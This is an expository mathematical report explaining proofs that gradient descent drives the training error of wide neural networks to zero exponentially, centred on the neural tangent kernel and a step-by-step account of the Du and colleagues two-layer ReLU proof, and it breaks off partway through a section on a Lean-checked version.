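# Exponential convergence of gradient descent to zero training error in overparameterised neural networks

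## What it means for training error to fall exponentially

Gradient descent reduces the value of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Nearly all neural networks learn by some version of it, and the function being reduced is the training error, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on its training examples. This function has a complicated shape, and in general gradient descent can stall while the error is still high. Since 2018, however, mathematicians have proved that for sufficiently wide networks, gradient descent reduces the training error to zero exponentially fast, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

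A simple network takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ a_r σ(w_r · x), summed over r = 1, …, m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector w_r, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by an output weight a_r. The most common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The width of the layer is m. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next, and H is the number of hidden layers.

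Now collect all the adjustable numbers, p of them, into one long vector w. The training set consists of n inputs x_1, …, x_n with their labels y_1, …, y_n. The residual r is the list of n differences r_i = f(x_i) − y_i, and the squared loss is half the sum of their squares:

L(w) = ½ (r_1² + … + r_n²).

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the update w(k+1) = w(k) − η ∇L(w(k)), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L increases fastest. As η shrinks to zero, the updates approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). When η is small, k steps of gradient descent follow the flow for a time of about ηk. Most proofs begin with the flow because its algebra is simpler.

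Exponential convergence means that the training loss after k steps, L(k), satisfies L(k) ≤ (1 − c)^k L(0) for some fixed c between 0 and 1. If c is 0.01, this bound falls by a factor of a million about every 1,400 steps. An error that shrinks like 1/k takes about a million steps to fall by the first factor of a million, and about a trillion steps in total to fall by the second. Optimisation papers call exponential convergence "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the bound falls linearly with k.

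### The puzzle of 2016

A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. By 2016 such networks were normal in image recognition, and it surprised nobody that they could fit their training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, in which every label was replaced with a random one. A picture of a horse was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "horse". Because the images gave no clue to their labels, the experimenters expected training to slow down badly or fail, and were surprised when it did not.

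Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels with the same step-size schedule they had used for the true labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Their version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random labels, as did a plain network with three hidden layers of width 512. A plain network with a single hidden layer reached 99.34 per cent. On new images, all of them scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels, again without retuning. One network, AlexNet, did not converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

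Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started to fit them sooner than they fitted real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues guessed that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give each its own label. Their guess agrees well with later theory.

Most of the debate since has been about the other half of the finding, how networks that can memorise anything still do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still takes the experiment as evidence that deep networks do not form a simple class of models, even in an effective sense. Like image models, language models can memorise data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that every language model with enough capacity memorised small data sets completely, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*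 (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for its small transformers on random labels, and the total again grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d parameters can produce any labels on n inputs of dimension d, so some setting of its weights fits the training data perfectly. But as Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, this does not explain why gradient descent finds such a setting from a random start.

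A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every point where a convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum, but the loss of a network is not convex in the weights. For example, the network f = a·b·x has two weights, and its loss on the single training example x = 1, y = 1 is ½(ab − 1)². This loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is ½ halfway between them, at a = b = 0. The gradient is also zero there, so gradient descent that starts at the origin stays there.

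Earlier work had tried to show that real networks avoid such traps. Soudry and Carmon showed in 2016 that once m times d is at least n, every differentiable local minimum of a two-layer ReLU network has zero training error. But the ReLU makes the loss non-smooth, and nobody could show that gradient descent ends up at a differentiable local minimum. Other proofs covered the whole path of gradient descent but assumed Gaussian inputs and labels from a hidden "true" network, and neither assumption holds for photographs with random labels.

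### The residual equation

Two 2018 papers got past the difficulty by tracking the n residuals instead of the p weights that earlier proofs had tracked. One was by Du and colleagues, and the other, *Neural Tangent Kernel* by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, introduced the matrix that is central to the rest of this report.

Let J be the matrix with n rows and p columns whose i-th row is the gradient of the output f(x_i) with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, ∇L = J^T r, so gradient flow moves the weights at the rate dw/dt = −J^T r. A small movement of the weights changes the outputs by J times that movement, and the labels stay put. Therefore

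dr/dt = J (dw/dt) = −J J^T r = −K r, with K = J J^T.

This is exact, though ReLU needs care at its kink. K is the tangent kernel matrix, with one row and one column per training example. Its entry K_ij is the inner product of the output gradients for examples i and j, and it measures how much an update from example j changes the network's output on example i. For example, the entry for two photographs is large when their outputs depend on the same weights in much the same way.

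Since K is symmetric, there are n perpendicular directions in the space of residuals, its eigenvectors, along which K acts as plain multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue. None of the eigenvalues is negative, because v^T K v is the squared length of J^T v. Write λ_min(K) for the smallest. Then r^T K r is at least λ_min(K) times the squared length of r, and the loss obeys

dL/dt = r · (dr/dt) = −r^T K r ≤ −2 λ_min(K) L.

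If λ_min(K) stays above some λ > 0 for the whole of training, it follows that

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2λt).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets this out as a lemma about moving kernels, and the word "moving" matters. K may change as much as it likes during training, provided its smallest eigenvalue never drops below λ. (The inequality behind the lemma, with half the squared gradient on one side and λL on the other, is a case of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PL condition, which can replace convexity in many convergence proofs.)

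Overparameterisation matters because the number of parameters p limits the rank of K. The matrix J has p columns, so J and K both have rank at most p. With fewer parameters than examples, K must have a zero eigenvalue, and no small change to the weights can reduce some combination of the residuals. Having p ≥ n removes that obstacle but does not guarantee that K is nonsingular. If two training inputs are identical, their rows in J are too, and K is singular however many parameters the network has. This is expected, since no function can give two different labels to one input.

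The rate 2λ is a worst case. When K is constant, the residual splits into n independent pieces, one per eigenvector, and the piece with eigenvalue λ_i shrinks as exp(−λ_i t). Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST and a network of width 10,000: 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The residual falls by a factor of e in about 22 units of time along the leading direction and about 1,280 along the third, and the other 509 directions are slower. Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason to stop training early, because they thought the slow directions were mostly noise.

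The bound exp(−2λt) is calculated as though the whole residual lay in the slowest direction, which is rarely true for real labels. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) describes the standard bound's curve as "typically quite flat" compared with the fast convergence seen in experiments. A guarantee of exponential convergence can therefore be correct and still give a poor estimate of training time.

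### Finite steps, and a case with two examples

For gradient descent proper, each update changes the weights by −η J^T r(k). To first order the residual then becomes

r(k+1) ≈ (I − ηK) r(k),

where I is the identity matrix. The relation is exact if f depends linearly on its weights, and otherwise it leaves out terms that come from the curvature of f. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i, one step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ_i. The worst factor is therefore the larger of |1 − ηλ_max| and |1 − ηλ_min|, and the same expression governs the contraction rate in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026). All the factors lie strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when λ_min > 0 and η < 2/λ_max. Past that limit the residual along the top eigenvector overshoots by more each time and grows, at least while K holds still; real networks sometimes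 tolerate larger steps.

Take two training examples whose output gradients have length 1 and inner product ½, so that

K = [[1, 1/2], [1/2, 1]].

A linear model f(x) = w · x with two inputs of unit length at an angle of 60 degrees has precisely this K. The eigenvalues are 1.5, for the direction in which both residuals are equal, and 0.5, for the direction in which they are opposite. Here is what a single step does for several step sizes:

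| Step size η | Factor on the 1.5 direction | Factor on the 0.5 direction | Loss after one step, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 of its value |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 of its value |
| 1.3 | −0.95 | 0.35 | 0.90 of its value |
| 1.4 | −1.10 | 0.30 | 1.21 times its value |

At η = 1 both components halve in size at every step, so the loss falls by a factor of exactly four per step and about a million over ten steps. No other step size does as well in the worst case. The iteration diverges when η exceeds 2/λ_max = 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

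Suppose η = 1 and the residual starts at r = (1, 0), so the model is wrong by one unit on the first example and right on the second. The first step gives (0, −½), which corrects the first example completely but pushes the second off by half a unit because the two gradients overlap. The next steps give (¼, 0), (0, −⅛), and so on. The off-diagonal entries of K measure this interference between examples. If the overlap is 0.99 instead of ½, the eigenvalues become 1.99 and 0.01. The best step size is still 1, but the residual can now shrink by as little as one per cent per step, and the millionfold reduction takes nearly 690 steps. Inputs that are nearly alike make λ_min small, which is the reasoning behind Zhang and colleagues' guess about noise images, since those are very different from one another.

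### Why a real network is harder

For the linear model, J is the table of inputs, so K never changes. In a neural network, the output gradients depend on the current weights, so K changes as gradient descent updates them. In the two-weight example from before, K is the single number a² + b². It equals 2 at the solution a = b = 1 and 0 at the origin, which is why gradient descent gets stuck there. A good K at the start of training therefore does not by itself guarantee that K stays good.

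Any proof has to deal with a circularity, which Zhao spells out. The loss falls exponentially if λ_min(K) stays bounded away from zero. K stays close to its initial value if the weights do not move far. The weights do not move far if the loss falls quickly, because the speed of gradient flow is the norm of J^T r, which shrinks along with r.

Integrating that speed over all time shows that, if the eigenvalues of K stay between λ and λ_max, the weights never move further from their starting point than √λ_max/λ times the initial length of the residual. In the two-point example with r = (1, 0), this bound is 2.45 and the true distance is 1.15. To avoid circular reasoning, one assumes that K is well behaved up to some moment and shows that the weights have by then moved less than the assumption allowed for, so there is no first moment at which K could stop being well behaved. This works only if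 K stays well behaved when the weights move as far as the bound permits. The best-known candidate for making K this insensitive to the weights' movement is the width of the network.

### Infinite width

The factor 1/√m in front of the sum makes each neuron's contribution to the output small and makes K an average over all m neurons. As m grows, this average approaches a fixed value by the law of large numbers, so the random starting weights matter less and less. A wider network can also change its output by a useful amount while each weight barely moves, because many tiny changes add up.

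Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. At finite width, K is random at the start and varies during training. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, the initial K converges to a limit kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights, and K stays at that limit throughout training. They also proved that the limit kernel is positive definite for inputs of unit length, provided the activation is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. The smallest eigenvalue λ_0 of the limit kernel matrix is therefore strictly positive when the inputs are distinct and have unit length. Training an infinitely wide network on the squared loss then amounts to solving dr/dt = −K r with constant K, and the loss goes to zero exponentially.

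That result fixes a training time T first and then sends the widths to infinity, in the proof one layer after another, so it shows only that K is constant up to T. But a network reaches zero error only as time goes to infinity, and the theorem does not rule out that, at any given width, K drifts away after long training. The proof also needs an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, though Jacot and colleagues doubted that this restriction was essential and used ReLU networks in their own experiments. There they saw K "inflate" over 200 training steps, visibly at width 500 and much less at width 10,000. The narrower networks even converged faster, as one would expect when K grows. Movement of K threatens convergence only when it lowers the smallest eigenvalue.

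Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, removed the time restriction and brought the result closer to finite networks. They compared a network with its linearisation, which keeps only the first-order change in the output as the weights move from their starting values. The linearised model has a constant K and an exact solution. They proved that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the real network's output stays within order 1/√m of the linearised model's output throughout training, and the real network's K changes by at most order 1/√m. This holds for any step size below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limit kernel.

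Each step multiplies the bound on the residual by 1 − ηλ_0/3. The 1/3 arises because the proof reserves one third of λ_0 for the gap between the random initial K and its limit, and another third for the drift of K during training, which leaves one third to drive convergence.

Lee and colleagues tested this on real networks. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 to tell horses from planes on 256 CIFAR images, and its loss curves closely matched those of its linearisation on both the training images and new ones. The same was true of a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR10 images with noisy gradients and momentum. This is good evidence that the linear picture describes some real training runs, but both networks are very wide for their tasks. The first has almost 17 million weights between its hidden layers and only 256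 training examples. Lee and colleagues also found that the error of the linear picture grows with the size of the data set, so larger data sets need wider networks to keep it small.

Their theorem does cover finite networks, but only those whose width exceeds some threshold. Part of that threshold has the form (18 C³ R/λ_0²)², where R bounds the initial residual and C is a constant that may depend on the depth and the number of examples n. The proof gives no value for C, so a reader can't tell whether the threshold is a thousand neurons or 10^30. Halving λ_0 multiplies this part of the threshold by sixteen. The proof also keeps a smoothness condition on the activation that ReLU does not satisfy. Du and colleagues had already proved convergence for a two-layer ReLU network, with a required width that grows as an explicit power of n, though still up to an unstated constant.

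*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the exponential decay to losses other than the squared loss. The rate is again set by λ_min of the limit kernel, and the width must again be "large enough". To guarantee convergence for a particular network and data set, we need to replace "large enough" with a number or a condition we can check. The proofs that do this either show that λ_min(K) stays away from zero throughout training or avoid the need for that condition.

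## A two-layer ReLU network: the 2018 proof step by step

Du and colleagues' guarantee for a two-layer ReLU network requires a width that grows with the number of training examples. Their proof uses only linear algebra and standard probability bounds, and many later proofs follow its plan.

### The network and the theorem

The two-layer network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r σ(w_r · x), where σ is the ReLU. Each weight vector w_r is initially drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, and each output weight a_r is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, and the output weights stay fixed. The loss is still neither convex nor smooth in the first-layer weights.

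The random signs a_r keep the initial error small. For an input x of unit length, w_r · x is initially a standard Gaussian, and its ReLU averages about 0.4. If every a_r were +1, the m terms would add up and the output would be of order √m. With random signs they mostly cancel, and the output has mean zero and variance ½ at any width. With n labels of bounded size, the squared length of the initial residual is therefore of order n.

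The theorem assumes that the inputs have unit length, that the labels lie below some constant in size, and that λ_0, the smallest eigenvalue of the limit kernel, is positive. It then requires a width of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴ δ³) or more and a step size of order λ_0/n² or less. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step k satisfies

‖r(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ_0/2)^k ‖r(0)‖²,

where ‖r‖ is the length of the residual. Each step thus removes at least the fraction ηλ_0/2 of the remaining error. For gradient flow the same argument gives ‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ_0 t) ‖r(0)‖². A kernel that stood exactly at its limit would give exp(−2λ_0 t), so the proof gives away half of the rate.

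The probability 1 − δ is only over the random starting weights. The labels can be anything, including random labels like those Zhang and colleagues used, and the inputs need not be Gaussian, which earlier proofs required.

### The limit kernel in closed form

Call a neuron active on an input if its inner product with that input is zero or more. (At exactly zero the ReLU has no derivative, and this convention sets it to 1.) The gradient of f(x_i) with respect to w_r is a_r x_i/√m if neuron r is active on x_i, and zero if it is not. Multiplying the gradients for two examples and adding up over the neurons gives

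K_ij = (x_i · x_j) × (fraction of neurons active on both x_i and x_j),

since a_r² = 1 removes the signs. K depends on the weights only through the activation patterns, meaning the record of which neuron is active on which input. If the weights move without flipping any pattern, K does not change at all.

As the width grows, the fraction tends to the probability that a Gaussian vector w has a non-negative inner product with both inputs. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x_i and x_j matters, and its direction is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The neuron is active on x_i when this direction falls in the half circle centred on x_i. If the inputs are at an angle θ, the two half circles overlap in an arc of length π − θ out of 2π. For unit inputs the entry of the limit kernel is therefore

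cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives the kernel in this form. The factor (π − θ)/(2π) is older. It is half of 1 − θ/π, the simplest of the kernels that Cho and Saul studied as substitutes for infinitely large networks of on-off units in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011).

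On the diagonal θ = 0 and the entry is ½, because a random neuron is active on any given input half the time. For two inputs at 60 degrees the cosine is ½ and the overlap is a third of the circle, so the off-diagonal entry is 1/6:

K = [[1/2, 1/6], [1/6, 1/2]].

The eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, so λ_0 = 1/3. Their ratio is two, compared with three for the linear model on the same two inputs, which had eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The ReLU reduces the interference between the examples because some neurons respond to one input and not the other. With K held at this limit, the best step size is η = 2, which shrinks both components of the residual to a third of their size at each step. This cuts the loss by a factor of nine per step, compared with four for the linear model.

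### Which data sets make λ_0 zero

If the two inputs are identical, all four entries of the matrix are ½ and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue to be positive, so it does not apply. This is the right result, because identical inputs could have different labels, and no network could fit both.

Inputs that nearly coincide give a small λ_0. At an angle of one degree, it is about 0.0029, compared with 0.00015 for the linear model. For small angles, the ReLU's eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to θ and the linear model's in proportion to θ², so the ReLU separates close inputs much better. Even so, the required width grows as 1/λ_0⁴, and moving the pair from 60 degrees to one degree multiplies it by nearly 190 million.

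The first version of the paper, from October 2018, assumed that λ_0 was positive and cited earlier work for the claim that this holds unless the data are degenerate. The version that Du and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2019 replaced this assumption with a simple condition, that no two inputs are parallel.

Each input x_i defines a function f_i(w) that equals x_i where w · x_i ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. The limit kernel is the matrix of average inner products between these n functions. It is singular only if some weighted sum Σ α_i f_i, with weights not all zero, is zero for almost every w. Each f_i jumps by x_i across the hyperplane w · x_i = 0 and is constant elsewhere. If no two inputs are parallel, the n hyperplanes are all different, and each contains a point that lies on none of the others. Near such a point on the i-th hyperplane, only f_i jumps, so the sum jumps by α_i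 x_i. A sum that is zero for almost every w cannot jump, so α_i = 0. This holds for every i, so the kernel is positive definite.

Two inputs are parallel if one is a multiple of the other, as with x and 2x. A network without bias terms (trainable constants added inside each neuron) satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so it cannot give x and 2x unrelated labels. Parallel inputs of unit length are either identical or opposite.

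Opposite inputs show that the condition is stronger than necessary. For the pair x and −x, the angle is π, the overlap is zero and the limit kernel is [[1/2, 0], [0, 1/2]]. This gives λ_0 = 1/2, the largest possible value. With probability one, each neuron is active on exactly one of the two inputs, so the two examples use separate halves of the network and do not interfere.

Yet the condition cannot simply be weakened to "no two inputs identical". The ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x whatever the weights are. If six inputs lie at the corners of a regular hexagon centred on the origin and are labelled +1 and −1 in turn, the three opposite pairs need differences that no linear function produces, so the network cannot fit the labels at any width. The limit kernel is singular on these inputs. Going round the hexagon, its first row is 1/2, 1/6, −1/12,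 0, −1/12, 1/6, and the vector with alternating signs has eigenvalue 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 0. The result of Jacot and colleagues requires only distinct inputs of unit length because it concerns networks with bias terms, which do not have this limitation.

### The proof for gradient flow

**K starts close to its limit.** Each entry of the initial K is an average over m independent neurons. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n² entries are within order √(log(n/δ)/m) of their means. The spectral norm of an n by n matrix, which is the most it can stretch a unit vector, is at most n times its largest absolute entry, so the difference between the initial K and its limit has norm at most of order n√(log(n/δ)/m). The eigenvalues shift by at most this norm, so a width of order n² log(n/δ)/λ_0² keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the initial K above ¾λ_0.

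**Small movements switch few neurons on or off.** Suppose no weight vector has moved further than a distance R from its start. Neuron r could have switched on or off for x_i only if its starting value w_r(0) · x_i was within R of zero. That value has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. At R = 0.01, on average fewer than one neuron in a hundred could have switched for a given input.

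The weights during training depend on their starting values, so the proof can't treat them as fresh Gaussian draws. Du and colleagues instead count the neurons that could flip somewhere within the radius R. This count depends only on the starting weights, so it holds for every path that stays inside the radius.

An entry K_ij changes only through neurons that flip on x_i or on x_j, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. The expected total change over all n² entries is therefore at most 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so the total change is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. No eigenvalue moves by more than the total change. If R is a small constant times δλ_0/n², the smallest eigenvalue falls by at most another quarter of λ_0 and stays above ½λ_0.

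**A falling loss limits the movement.** As long as the smallest eigenvalue is at least ½λ_0, the residual equation gives ‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λ_0 t/2) ‖r(0)‖. The gradient for one weight vector is a sum of n terms, each at most |r_i|/√m long, so the vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖. Integrating the exponential over all time gives a total distance of at most

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ_0 √m).

(The published version of this lemma omits the factor 2, which affects only the constant.) The distance is finite even for infinite training time and shrinks as 1/√m.

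The network can still learn because each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m, which the prefactor 1/√m scales to a change of order 1/m in the output, and the m changes add up to order 1. The weight matrix as a whole moves about as far in a wide network as in a narrow one, but each neuron moves less and a smaller fraction of neurons flip.

Each of the last two steps assumes the other's conclusion, a circularity that Zhao spells out. To resolve it, the proof takes m large enough that the bound on the distance travelled, 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ_0√m), is less than R. Suppose some weight vector does reach distance R, and consider the first moment when one does. Until then every vector was within R, so the smallest eigenvalue was at least ½λ_0. The distance travelled is therefore at most the bound above, which is less than R, a contradiction. So no weight vector ever reaches distance R, and the exponential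 decay holds for all time. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, has since written out the same argument for a smooth activation in a form that a computer can check.

### Where the sixth power of n comes from

The width requirement is just the statement that the distance travelled is less than R. Written out, √m must exceed 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ_0 R), and each ingredient can be followed into the final formula:

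| Ingredient | Factor in √m | Factor in m |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient for one neuron adds up n residuals | √n | n |
| The initial residual has length up to order √(n/δ) | √(n/δ) | n/δ |
| The weights keep moving for a time of order 1/λ_0 | 1/λ_0 | 1/λ_0² |
| The permitted radius R is of order δλ_0/n² | n²/(δλ_0) | n⁴/(δ²λ_0²) |
| Product | n³/(λ_0² δ^(3/2)) | n⁶/(λ_0⁴ δ³) |

This requirement is much larger than the one from the start of the proof, n²/λ_0² with a logarithmic factor. Four of its six powers of n come from the radius R, which is tiny because the proof bounds the effect of the flips on the eigenvalues by adding up the absolute changes of all n² entries. That bound would be accurate only if all the change were in a single entry. In a real network the change spreads over the whole matrix, so the bound is very loose.

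Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the plan of the proof but replaced its crude estimates with tighter ones. They measured the change in the Gram matrix in the Frobenius norm, and used the independence of the neurons where Du and colleagues had used Markov's inequality. This reduced the required width to order n⁴/λ_0⁴ and made its dependence on 1/δ logarithmic.

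The width requirement is loose even for two training examples. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, with labels no larger than 1 and a ten per cent chance of failure allowed for each random estimate, the proof with its constants kept in requires more than a billion neurons. That number comes from the method of proof and has little to do with how many neurons gradient descent needs.

### Steps of finite size

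Real gradient descent jumps, and a jump can carry a neuron across the kink of the ReLU. The relation r(k+1) = (I − ηK) r(k) then fails for that neuron. Du and colleagues argue by induction. They assume that the loss has fallen at the stated rate up to step k, which limits the movement so far to 4√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ_0√m), twice the bound for the flow. Then they split the neurons, for each input, into those that started too far from the kink to cross it and the few that might cross. For the former the linear relation is exact, and the latter enter as an error term. The result is

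‖r(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ_0 + 2Cηn²R/δ + 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ + η²n²) ‖r(k)‖²,

with C a constant. The term −ηλ_0 is the progress, and it uses the fact that the smallest eigenvalue is still at least ½λ_0. The two terms with R come from the neurons that might cross the kink. They are proportional to η, just as the progress is, so a smaller step does not help against them. They have to be small because R is small, which is to say because the network is wide.

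The last term, η²n², is the squared length of the jump, which is why the step size is capped. When η is below λ_0/(4n²), this term is at most a quarter of the progress, ηλ_0. If R is small enough that the other two terms add up to at most another quarter, half of the progress remains, and the factor is 1 − ηλ_0/2.

The n² here is again a generous estimate of the square of K's largest eigenvalue, which cannot exceed n because the n diagonal entries are all at most 1. A linear model whose largest eigenvalue was n would converge with any step size below 2/n, and the theorem's cap is smaller than 2/n by a factor of order n/λ_0. For the pair at 60 degrees, setting the unstated constant to 1 gives η = 1/12, which guarantees that each step reduces the loss by at least 1/72 of its value. At infinite width, η = 2 would cut the loss to a ninth at each step.

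### Training the output weights too

Fixing the second layer keeps the algebra short, but Du and colleagues also covered gradient flow when both layers are trained. K then gains a second matrix, built from the products σ(w_r · x_i) σ(w_r · x_j), which measures how updating the output weights on one example changes the output on another. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of K, and the proof drops it. The theorem therefore gives the same rate as before, although training would be faster if the second matrix were positive definite.

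The extra step is to show that the output weights also stay near their starting values, since their squares now appear in the first matrix. How fast an output weight moves depends on the largest of the mn starting values |w_r(0) · x_i|, and for Gaussian numbers this maximum grows only like the square root of a logarithm. The required width increases by a factor of log(m/δ) and is otherwise unchanged.

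### The experiment

Du and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data, with n = 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and labels drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They trained networks of several widths for 100 passes over the data with one fixed step size, and recorded the training loss, the share of the mn activation patterns that had changed since initialisation, and the greatest distance any weight vector had moved. In wider networks the loss fell faster, fewer patterns changed and the greatest distance was smaller, all consistent with the proof.

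The experiment supports the mechanism but does little to test the width threshold. Its data are favourable, because random points in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. The limit kernel is therefore close to a quarter of the matrix of inner products x_i · x_j plus a quarter of the identity, which puts λ_0 near ¼. The theorem then requires about 2.6 × 10²⁰ neurons, even with the unstated constant set to 1 and δ ignored, which is more than any computer can hold. So the experiment shows the predicted behaviour at widths far below those at which the theorem applies.

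Wider networks converged faster, which seems to conflict with the results of Jacot and colleagues, whose narrow networks were faster because K grew during training. The frozen second layer probably explains the difference. Here, each diagonal entry of K is the fraction of neurons active on one input, which cannot exceed 1 however large the weights become, so K has little room to grow. Du and colleagues attribute the speed of wide networks to a more stable K with a larger smallest eigenvalue. Part of this advantage exists before training begins, because random variation in K's entries spreads its eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalue of a finite network's K is on average below λ_0.

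The theorem also gives the same rate for every set of labels, but Zhang and colleagues had found that random labels take somewhat longer to fit than true ones. Arora and colleagues refined the proof to account for this. If the starting weights are small and the network is wide enough, the loss after k steps is close to ½‖(I − ηK)^k y‖², where K is the limit kernel and y the list of labels. The loss therefore falls faster when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues. On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR, this was true of the true labels but not of random ones, and the network fit the true labels faster.

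Smaller starting weights, however, require a wider network, by a factor of 1/κ² if their standard deviation is κ instead of 1. The starting values w_r(0) · x_i are then closer to zero, so a given movement of the weights flips more activation patterns. The limit kernel stays the same, since whether a neuron is active depends only on the direction of its weight vector.

### Why the width does not depend on the accuracy

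*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018), which appeared two months before the paper by Du and colleagues, had already built a convergence proof on the observation that few activation patterns change. Li and Liang also trained the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, but for classification, with the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class) and gradients computed on small batches of examples. Their data come in clusters, several per class, and clusters of different classes are well separated.

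The proof compares the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", in which every neuron keeps its initial activation pattern. The pseudo gradient is large unless the error is small, so following it reduces the error. The two gradients agree exactly on most neurons for a limited number of steps, and for longer in wider networks. The network must be wide enough for this agreement to last until training ends.

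Training time depends on the target error ε. In Li and Liang's simplified case, with one point per cluster and gradients on the full data set, the gradient on a typical neuron is only guaranteed to be at least of order ε while the error exceeds ε. Each step then lowers the loss by order ηmε², so training needs about 1/(ηmε²) steps. The two gradients agree for about ε/(η√m) steps, so the proof needs a width m of order 1/ε⁶, up to logarithms, for training to finish in that time. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies this width by about a million, and the guarantee does not reach zero error at any finite width.

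In the proof of Du and colleagues, the required width does not depend on the target accuracy. The speed of the weights shrinks in proportion to the residual, which shrinks exponentially, so the total distance they travel is finite. A network that satisfies the width condition can therefore train indefinitely without its weights leaving the safe radius, and its training error goes to zero.

Some of the difference comes from the loss function, not the method of proof. The squared loss can reach zero at finite weights, whereas the cross-entropy of a correctly classified example is always positive and approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. Driving the cross-entropy to zero therefore requires the weights to move arbitrarily far from their initial values.

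Li and Liang also bounded the error on new data from the same clusters, which Du and colleagues did not attempt. The required width and number of steps depend on how many clusters there are and how far apart they lie, but not on the dimension of the inputs. Treating every training example as its own cluster turns their theorem into one about fitting arbitrary labels. The width is then a polynomial in the number of examples and in the inverse of the smallest distance between two of them, so inputs that nearly coincide require a wider network here too.

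## A machine-checked theorem that states its widths in numbers

Du and colleagues left a constant unstated in their required width, so their theorem can't be used to calculate how wide a particular network has to be. In November 2026 Zhu published a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhu wrote out all the constants, so readers can calculate the required width.

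Earlier machine-checked work on neural networks dealt with other questions. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function and Formal Proof of the Universal Approximation Theorem*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that networks can approximate the functions we need, but this leaves open whether gradient descent finds the right weights.

### The theorem

Zhu's network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r σ(w_r · x + b_r). Gradient flow trains the output weights a_r and the first-layer weights w_r, while the biases b_r keep their random starting values. The activation σ must be bounded and differentiable, with a derivative that is bounded and changes no faster than some fixed rate. The function tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, meets these conditions, and Zhu also proved this in Lean. The ReLU does not, because it is unbounded and its derivative jumps.

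The starting weights come in pairs. One draws m/2 neurons at random, copies each of them, and gives the two copies output weights +1 and −1. The copies cancel, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero and the initial residual is −y, where y is the list of labels. If λ_0 is positive and the width exceeds two explicit thresholds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ_0 t/2)

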